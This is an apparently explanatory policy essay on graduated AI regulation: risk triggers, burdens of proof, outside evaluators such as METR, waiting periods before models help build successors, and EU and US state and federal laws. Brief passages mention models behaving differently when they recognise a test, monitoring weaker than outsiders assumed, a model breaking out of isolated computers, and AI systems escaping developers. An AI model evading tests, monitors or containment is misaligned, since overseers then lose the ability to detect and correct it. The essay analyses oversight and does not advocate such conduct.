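The trial was already out of date when the results appeared. Participants began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and two newer models came out before they finished. When the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had already written a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed. If the relevant ability doubled every four months, it would have nearly quadrupled in the almost eight months between the first session and publication.

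Much of this delay is hard to avoid. Researchers can't test a model before it exists, novices need weeks to learn laboratory skills, and checking the results takes months. Keeping a laboratory, an approved design and a pool of volunteers ready for each new model would help. Tracking which steps participants complete would also help, because researchers could then learn something from the many who never finish.

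A late result is more useful as evidence of danger than as evidence of safety. If novices do much better with last year's model, they will probably do at least as well with this year's, but this year's model might help them even if last year's did not.

By October 2026 Anthropic's own account had become more worrying. In a message reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with biological work. He added that it had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Amodei was defending his company's safety record, and a published trial would be better evidence than his message.

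### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is ambiguous, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Lawmakers can presume that a model is safe, or that it is dangerous, until someone shows otherwise.

Suppose a law required strict safeguards for any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of success on a typical laboratory task. Hong and colleagues found a range of 0.74 to 2.62 for this effect, so the same trial would lead to opposite decisions depending on the law's default. If models counted as safe by default, a regulator would have to show that the effect was two or more. The regulator would fail because the range starts below two, and the safeguards would stay off. If models counted as dangerous by default, the developer would have to show that the effect was less than two. The developer would fail because the range extends above two, and the safeguards would stay on.

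Whether the developer can meet its burden of proof also depends on the limit the law sets. If the law required safeguards only for models that tripled the chance of success, the developer could meet that burden, at least for the models of mid-2025. A law that assigns the burden without saying how large an effect is acceptable leaves the hardest cases undecided.

The burden of proof also affects which studies people fund. If a model is presumed safe, its developer has little reason to fund a large trial, because an inconclusive result leaves the developer free to continue. A developer whose model is presumed dangerous has a reason to fund a trial large enough to give a clear answer. But no study can rule out every danger, so a demanding standard of proof could keep strict duties on harmless models indefinitely.

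Lawmakers could set the burden of proof according to the cost of the safeguard, making developers prove safety to avoid the cheaper duties and regulators prove danger before imposing the most drastic ones. Acting on weak evidence makes sense when a safeguard costs little compared with the harm it may prevent, and Anthropic reported that its Level 3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost to the company. Stopping a model's development would cost much more, so it should require stronger evidence.

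A precaution that one company takes may not persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and other developers to act, but found that its own uncertainty made for a "weak external case".

### Who does the testing

The developer, an outside evaluator, a government institute or evaluators working inside the company can do the testing. Testers who can see more tend to be less free to report what they find.

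| Tester | Access | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | None | Pays the cost if a model crosses the threshold |
| Paid outside evaluator | What the developer agrees to share | Weak if it needs repeat business | The developer may choose a lenient one |
| Evaluators inside the company | Close to that of an employee | Depends on who pays and who can remove them | The company may control what they publish |
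| Government institute | Set by law or agreement | Does not depend on the developer's money | Staff are hard to hire, and politicians may interfere |

Developers know their models best and can test them earliest, so even a strict regime will rely on much of their work. They also have a commercial reason to conclude that a model is still below the threshold. An outside evaluator reduces this conflict of interest, unless the developer can choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient.

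If five evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, the model gets through 20% of the time when a regulator chooses one evaluator at random. If the developer can hire all five and publish only the most favourable result, the model gets through 67% of the time. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluator or by requiring the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissions. Having one evaluator examine several companies in the same way also helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results of a pilot study that did this for AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

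METR is hard to classify as either a paid or an unpaid evaluator, because it is funded by donations but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators the company works with, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models and owning no shares in the company under review.

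In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, but Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Amodei had compared such embedded evaluators to government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators who are there every day can see how a decision develops and ask for records that the company might not think to send.

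Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has given METR. He also doubts METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He writes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. His point about authority is the hardest to answer, because even an evaluator that relies on donations instead of a company's money has no right to continued access unless a law or a binding contract gives it one.

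Even if evaluators were completely independent, Cotra thinks it would be premature to talk of "auditing" or "verifying" loss-of-control risks, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. She wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can develop standards by arguing over it.

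A government institute can have legal powers that a charity lacks, and it can read secret evidence without relying on a developer's goodwill. AISI published an account of the Mythos 5 incident even though the incident had happened during its own testing. But that is only one example, and an institute whose government wants to promote the AI industry may be under pressure to stay quiet. Any outside tester is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

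### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how access affects what an evaluator can conclude and publish. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the report's section on misalignment. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report but did not have the broader access that the company announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

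Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training, so the reassurance will not last as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

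A reassuring report is worth little if its methods would also have rated a dangerous model as low-risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is high-risk, and the methods correctly rate 95% of low-risk models as low-risk. If they also give that rating to 60% of high-risk models, a low-risk rating reduces the chance that the model is high-risk only from 10% to about 7%. If they give it to just 10% of high-risk models, the chance falls to about 1%. Regulators therefore need to know how often a method misses a known problem, which they can learn by having testers plant problems for it to find.

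METR received much more information for its assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and time with its researchers, according to Brinsa. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

Anthropic redacted so much that readers could check little of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry if faster AI research is a danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR was at least able to disclose where redactions had affected its findings.

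The October reviewers could publish everything they wrote, but they had seen only Anthropic's own account. The November team had seen much of the underlying evidence and could publish little of it. A government institute with a legal right to the full evidence could act on it without publishing it. This would not meet Cotra's demand for open evidence, because the public would still have to trust the institute's judgment.

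## Deciding what each step requires

Legislators have to decide in advance which duty goes with which evidence, so that a regulator who learns that a model has reached a trigger knows what must happen next. A stricter step imposes a greater burden, so it should require stronger evidence and prevent some harm that the lighter steps would not.

### Six steps, from reporting to a halt

| Step | What it prevents | Main cost | Time to set up | Evidence that would justify it |
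|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Dangers known only to the developer | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Months | A plausible route to serious harm |
| Outside testing | Mistaken or self-serving assessments | Fees, delay and access to secrets | About six months, longer to train enough evaluators | Early tests that cannot rule out danger |
| Stronger security and misuse safeguards | Theft of weights, harmful help to users | Slower research, refusal of some legitimate requests | Months for filters, years for the best security | Signs that a model is near a dangerous ability |
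| Power to block or withdraw a model | Use of a model whose safeguards are too weak | Lost benefits, possible political misuse | A new statute | Significant risk that remains after safeguards |
| Limits on using new models to build the next | Progress too fast for people to check | Slower research | Weeks in one company, a statute for all | Measured acceleration of AI research |
| Halt to training | Harm from a model that nobody can control | Loss of the model's benefits, ground lost to rivals | Seconds for one run, probably years for a verified international halt | Loss of control, or no safeguard that works |

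Publication comes first because it places little burden on developers and supplies evidence for every later decision. Under the framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, a developer would name an officer accountable for its safety policy, certify every year that it had followed the policy, and publish a risk report at least every six months. Someone who read only the public report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. Anthropic's own August report may not meet this standard, because Anthropic acknowledged only in the private version that AI might already have doubled the speed of its research.

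Outside testing would become mandatory within six months of the law's passage. Anthropic concedes that there are not yet enough mature evaluators, and suggests that governments fund and license them and, when the stakes are high, assign the best ones to developers at random. Some companies have started outside testing without a law. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and monitoring from inside the company.

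Blocking a model is the first step that can override a developer's decision. Anthropic's framework offers legislators several versions of this power. In each, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use, though this works only if the developer still controls every copy.

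To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it in time.

To justify a strict step, the agency also needs evidence that the lighter steps are not enough. In the earlier example, a rule that cost 10 and prevented damage of 100 was worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeded 10%. Suppose that rule blocks a model. If filters and security already prevent 80% of the damage, blocking can prevent only the remaining 20, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeds 50%. The agency therefore has to test how well the safeguards work as well as what the model can do.

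A halt to training is the most drastic step. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it compared already set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. One company can stop its own training quickly, but a halt across the industry is much harder to arrange. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, modelled loosely on arms-control treaties. According to Scientific American, the company said that all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed down.

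### How Anthropic's proposals became stricter

Anthropic's proposals between 2024 and 2026 show how a sequence like this can develop. In 2024, *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, but the measures it proposed were modest. Companies would publish if-then policies and test results, someone would check that their statements were accurate, and regulators would encourage better safety practices without imposing unnecessary burdens.

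Anthropic's evidence at the time was a rapid improvement in models' general ability. In one year, the best score on a set of real programming problems had risen from about 2% to 49%. The company described the extra help models gave with weapons as still relatively small but growing quickly. It later supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

By June 2026, Amodei thought that the risks were "clearly here" and that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed regulating AI much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical tests and government power to block or reverse a release. Either an agency or licensed private organisations could do the testing.

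The turning point for him was Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and risks from AI acting on its own perhaps shortly after. The proposal covered all three risks, although only the cyber risk had been shown clearly. Covering them all is defensible if an agency's power to act takes a long time to create, since lawmakers can establish that power for every risk at once and still require separate evidence each time the agency uses it.

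Amodei's next reason was the speed of AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that progress had accelerated since about the summer and that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Some of the evidence came from research done by AI. *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. This suggests that new models could already speed up parts of an AI company's work, though one project cannot show when AI will be able to do all of it.

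In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over how fast the whole frontier advances. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or gave one to their staff. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. Under the June framework, it could block only deployment, which would do little about a model that was dangerous inside the company.

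Each proposal followed new evidence, but Anthropic had not said beforehand what evidence would lead it to the next one. In the 2024 post, it asked companies to adopt if-then rules but did not give governments one for moving from disclosure to compulsory testing. No agency could use Amodei's comparison with nuclear material as a trigger for that move. A legislature that copied the sequence would have to write the conditions for each stage itself, or the companies would keep deciding when each stage had arrived.

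### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to create better models, which then create even better ones. Amodei argues that it is a matter of degree. For years, developers have used models to write data filters and to make chips work more efficiently. At the extreme, an AI system might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and would be dangerous.

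His proposed dividing line is a waiting period. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic experimentally adopted its own 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier.

Waiting to use a new model delays the one after it by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the old model. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *w* days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new one. The delay is therefore *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, provided the research takes longer than the wait.

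| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The delay is small when the new model is only slightly more useful for research, and is almost the full wait when the model is a big advance. A fixed waiting period therefore suits a graduated regime unusually well. Legislators do not have to predict how quickly AI will accelerate research, because the delay automatically grows with the acceleration.

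The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing the ability to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. He calls the six-generation assumption optimistic, and the total also leaves out any progress made during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain would be only 42 days. Under the same assumption, waits of 90 days would gain 270 days.

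The wait also gives people time to examine a model before it influences the next one. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full round of tests and a decision, so a 14-day wait could end before a comparable assessment was complete. A 60-day wait would leave another month to fix any problems the tests found. The proposed law is much better than the company's rule at providing this time.

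The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between the two to investors' pressure to keep releasing models. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Häggström objects that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

A legal waiting period would also need careful definitions. A developer could divide one large advance into several small ones, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Measuring improvement from the last model that completed a wait would address this. If the wait began only at the end of training, a developer could also use an unfinished model for research before then. Applying the wait to checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, would address that problem.

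### Staged reviews at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI ties many of its safeguards to a model's stage of development and use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review gives OpenAI a chance to stop a dangerous model before thousands of employees, or the AI agents working for them, begin to rely on it.

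日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains research models without live internet access and that the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. Another system can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that isolated computers alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models.

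The value of a review depends on what the reviewers demand. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about the risk. But the company called this standard "aspirational" and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A model could therefore pass every review without anyone having shown that it meets the safety standard expected in those industries.

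Google DeepMind focuses more on what a model can do. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in force since April 2026, defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may create a heightened risk of severe harm. It also defines lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, explains that safeguards at the tracked levels are proportionate to the smaller harm. The tracked levels let the company respond to moderate danger without applying the measures it reserves for the worst cases.

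For models that reach the critical levels for weapons, cyberattack or harmful manipulation, the new version also recommends stronger protection against insiders and attackers who do not work for a state. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

Google's approach avoids imposing heavy duties on a weak model just because it is about to be released, but it depends on having identified the right dangers. Its first critical level for automated research applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than in the past, so the level is reached only after the acceleration has happened. Google's alert thresholds are supposed to give some warning before then. OpenAI reviews a new model earlier, before its staff can use it to speed up research.

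A law could combine the two approaches. Every frontier model would go through a review before training continued, before staff used it and before release, and its abilities would determine what the developer had to prove at each one. OpenAI already uses ability levels alongside its reviews. *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattack, which called for stronger safeguards.

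### Measures that cannot wait for a trigger

Some protections take so long to build that no useful trigger could come early enough. Anthropic's June framework includes among these disease surveillance, stockpiles, hardened infrastructure and the capacity to respond to an attack. It recommends reusable respirators for essential workers, systems that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, and a reserve of control equipment for power grids and water systems.

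Waiting for a trigger before building a stockpile would fail. If the stockpile takes three years to assemble and the other numbers stay as in the first example, the safety-margin formula puts the trigger 43 months of growth below the danger level, or at about 1/1,700 of it. Almost any model would set off a trigger that low, so it is simpler to start building now.

Early work on these measures is also less likely to be wasted than most regulation. Better pathogen detection would help against a natural epidemic, and a stronger water system would be harder for any attacker to damage, with or without AI, so the case for these measures depends less on forecasts about AI. They still compete for money with other public needs, so governments have to choose the projects that take longest or would be useful in the most situations.

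Cyber defence is also urgent because of what OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced models to repair systems before attackers have the same tools. Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as it does now, each within seven days. An agency that began hiring only after attackers had similar models would miss most of the window.

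Protection for model weights must also be in place before the danger arrives, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, described five levels of security. The highest is meant to stop most of the top-priority operations by the states with the strongest cyber capabilities. They judged that no developer could yet reach that level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Google recommends protection against insiders and non-state attackers, which is much less ambitious.

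A rule that required the highest security level as soon as a model became dangerous would therefore force a developer to break the rule or stop work. Governments can make the requirement achievable by paying for security research and secure data centres years in advance. They could also set intermediate duties, such as the regular attempts to break into a developer's own systems that the June framework would make compulsory.

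Resilience helps less against loss of control and automated research. Anthropic suggests ways to detect, contain or shut down AI systems that have escaped their developers, but admits that its ideas are otherwise undeveloped. Until someone finds better defences, developers and the people who oversee them have to provide most of the protection against these risks.

### Objections to the sequence

Critics who want stronger rules object that companies set too many of the standards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Anthropic itself warned in 2024 that under a rule requiring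 only disclosure, companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices".

Amodei replies that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. He wants testing by government agencies or organisations they license. But one option in his company's June framework would weaken that protection by letting the agency act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk. If a developer and its evaluator followed the procedure but both wrongly cleared a model, the agency would have no grounds to block it. Legislators who choose this option to prevent arbitrary decisions should at least let the agency order a second evaluation.

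David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. The revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most small firms, which partly answers his objection. A waiting period would also place the greatest burden on the companies with the best models.

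Control over the pace of the whole industry is harder to defend against Sacks's criticism. If every developer has to advance at a similar rate, a newcomer may never catch up with the present leaders. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it is ahead, so the company has both financial and mission-related reasons to favour a system that preserves its position. A law could reduce this problem by limiting only the most capable models and leaving other developers free to approach the frontier, but incumbents should not set that limit.

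Other critics think the strict steps would come too late or achieve too little. Häggström wants developers to stop, even if they have to do so alone. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's suggestion of a global slowdown was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

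Amodei rejects a general halt because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. He would combine slower progress at home with strict controls on chip exports to China. The argument about authoritarian states is weaker against a short delay than against a permanent stop, since a country that is ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. How long it can delay depends on the size of the lead and on whether the export controls work.

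A strict step could also take effect too easily. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 75 days and has to wait 90 days before using each one for research. Its researchers could never use their newest model, even if every test had found it harmless. Faster research also doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous, since the same tools can speed up work on safety. Lawmakers could allow new models to do safety research during the wait. Anthropic's voluntary rule allows this because it covers only research aimed at improving capabilities. An agency would then have to check that the company had not relabelled ordinary development as safety work.

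## Giving the triggers legal force

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2026, so a trigger reliably binds developers only when a law backs it. Legislators can write such a law in four main ways: by fixing a threshold in the statute, including stricter provisions that take effect automatically, letting an agency decide, or forbidding release without a licence.

### Four legal forms

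With a fixed threshold, the legislature writes a number into the law, and every developer above it has the same duties. Developers know which duties apply to them, and officials have little room to favour anyone. But if a model turns out to be far more dangerous than expected, its developer's duties stay the same until the legislature amends the law.

An automatic law includes stricter duties from the start, but they take effect only when AI meets a stated condition. Skladany, who teaches AI law at Penn State, argues for this approach in *Adaptive AI Laws*. He thinks developers would benefit from knowing in advance how their duties would change, and politicians would no longer have to guess which future to legislate for. He considers voluntary if-then commitments insufficient because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and leave companies to decide privately what is safe enough.

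Laws that take effect automatically already work in other fields. In the United States, extended unemployment benefits become available in a state once a measure of its unemployment passes a set level. Officials calculate that figure from routine records, which leaves little to dispute. Dangerous abilities in AI are much harder to measure, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. Even an automatic law would therefore need someone to decide and declare that a model has met the condition. US courts have long accepted laws that depend on such a declaration. In 1813 the Supreme Court upheld a law that revived trade restrictions once the president proclaimed that a stated event had occurred.

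A legislature can instead give an agency a general standard, such as "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and let the agency decide which models meet it. The agency can then act on evidence that nobody foresaw, but it can also act for bad reasons, and developers are likely to sue. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal judges decide for themselves what a vague phrase in a statute means, although they still generally defer to an agency's reasonable findings of fact.

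A licence requirement reverses the default, so a developer may not release a model until someone approves it, as with new medicines. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes an early licensing bill, under which the Department of Energy would have tested systems and developers could not have sold them until they met the safety criteria.

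| Form | Speed | Predictability | Openness to political abuse | Exposure to court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Immediate, but slow to change | High | Low | Low |
| Automatic step | Immediate once someone certifies the condition | High if the measure is clear | Moderate, through pressure on whoever certifies | Moderate, mostly over measurement |
| Agency decision | Days to months | Moderate | High without checks | High |
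| Licence | Immediate for unreleased models | Moderate | High, since officials can stall an applicant | High |

A licence is the safest form when officials are slow, because a dangerous model stays off the market until they decide. The same delay makes it the most wasteful form when models are harmless. An official who dislikes a company can also hurt it by leaving its application undecided, which is harder to challenge than an order. In the United States, a developer might argue that a model's output is speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking.

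Legislators can combine the forms. A two-stage design, for example, can pair a fixed threshold with an agency's decisions.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act sets a fixed threshold but allows exceptions. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

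A developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model against attackers and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

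The Act puts all these models in a single tier. A model that barely qualifies and one that gives expert help with a weapon come under the same four duties, although reducing the risk from the second should take more work. The Code of Practice is graduated, with tiers of risk. Developers who sign the Code also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Duties under the Code therefore grow with measured danger, but each company sets most of the thresholds itself.

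The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents vary by type of incident, and a worrying test result does not trigger any of them. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of three similar state laws. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that the state chose to require transparency rather than restrict what models can do, hoping to produce information that later policy would need. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

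These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it. They must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

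New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The much stricter version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final law omits that ban.

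Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three laws as nearly identical, except that Illinois adds compulsory independent audits. The annual audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). That is slow compared with the White House's timetable, which already requires frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

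| Law | Trigger | Does any duty grow with measured danger? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Not by a fixed step in the Act; yes in the Code, by tiers that developers define |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
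| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same | Only if the developer's own framework says so; every large developer has the same annual audit |

None of the state laws increases a company's duties when tests show that its model is more dangerous. Suppose two companies each earn $600 million and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In tests, one model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and the other successfully coaches a novice. The state laws put the same duties on both companies. Because the laws use fixed tiers based on size, calling them "risk-based" would be misleading.

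SB 53 gives if-then commitments some legal force. It requires a developer to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and then to do what it said. A company that promised strong security for models at a certain level and released such a model without it would break the law. But the company can weaken the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

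The fines are also small for the biggest developers. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. Anthropic's June framework calls for penalties that scale with worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations, but gives no figures.

These laws may still influence companies well beyond three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, and MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as "reverse federalism". However, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some state AI laws may face a federal challenge under an executive order, and that it is unclear how far their provisions for deferring to federal rules would protect them.

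### Three federal proposals

Three bills before Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to the comparison *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, Transformer, 4 December 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main power | Status on 5 December 2026 |
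|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Summary released 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release, and models must meet federal standards | Discussion draft |

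None of them is close to becoming law. Any bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties (Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and Republican Celeste Maloy).

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, with higher tiers for developers that spend more on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a "risk-based system" whose requirements vary with the developer's size. A large company with a harmless model would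 therefore have heavier duties than a smaller one with a dangerous model.

Unlike the earlier version, the revision would not replace the state laws. Trahan's office announced in November that the full text would follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say its reliance on outside verifiers would help keep it up to date. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the bill is resilient because technical experts make the technical decisions, and later legislation could replace the few passages that depend on the size of today's models. This would help the measurements keep up with the technology, but verifiers still need somebody to decide how much risk is too much. Much of that work would fall to a new official at the Commerce Department.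 *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version created the post in a single line of its definitions, even though the official would have to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the rules for licensing verifiers, and the definition of a substantial modification to a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that creates a full licensing system. An executive order in June rejected compulsory licensing (Akin, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026). By December, though, Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

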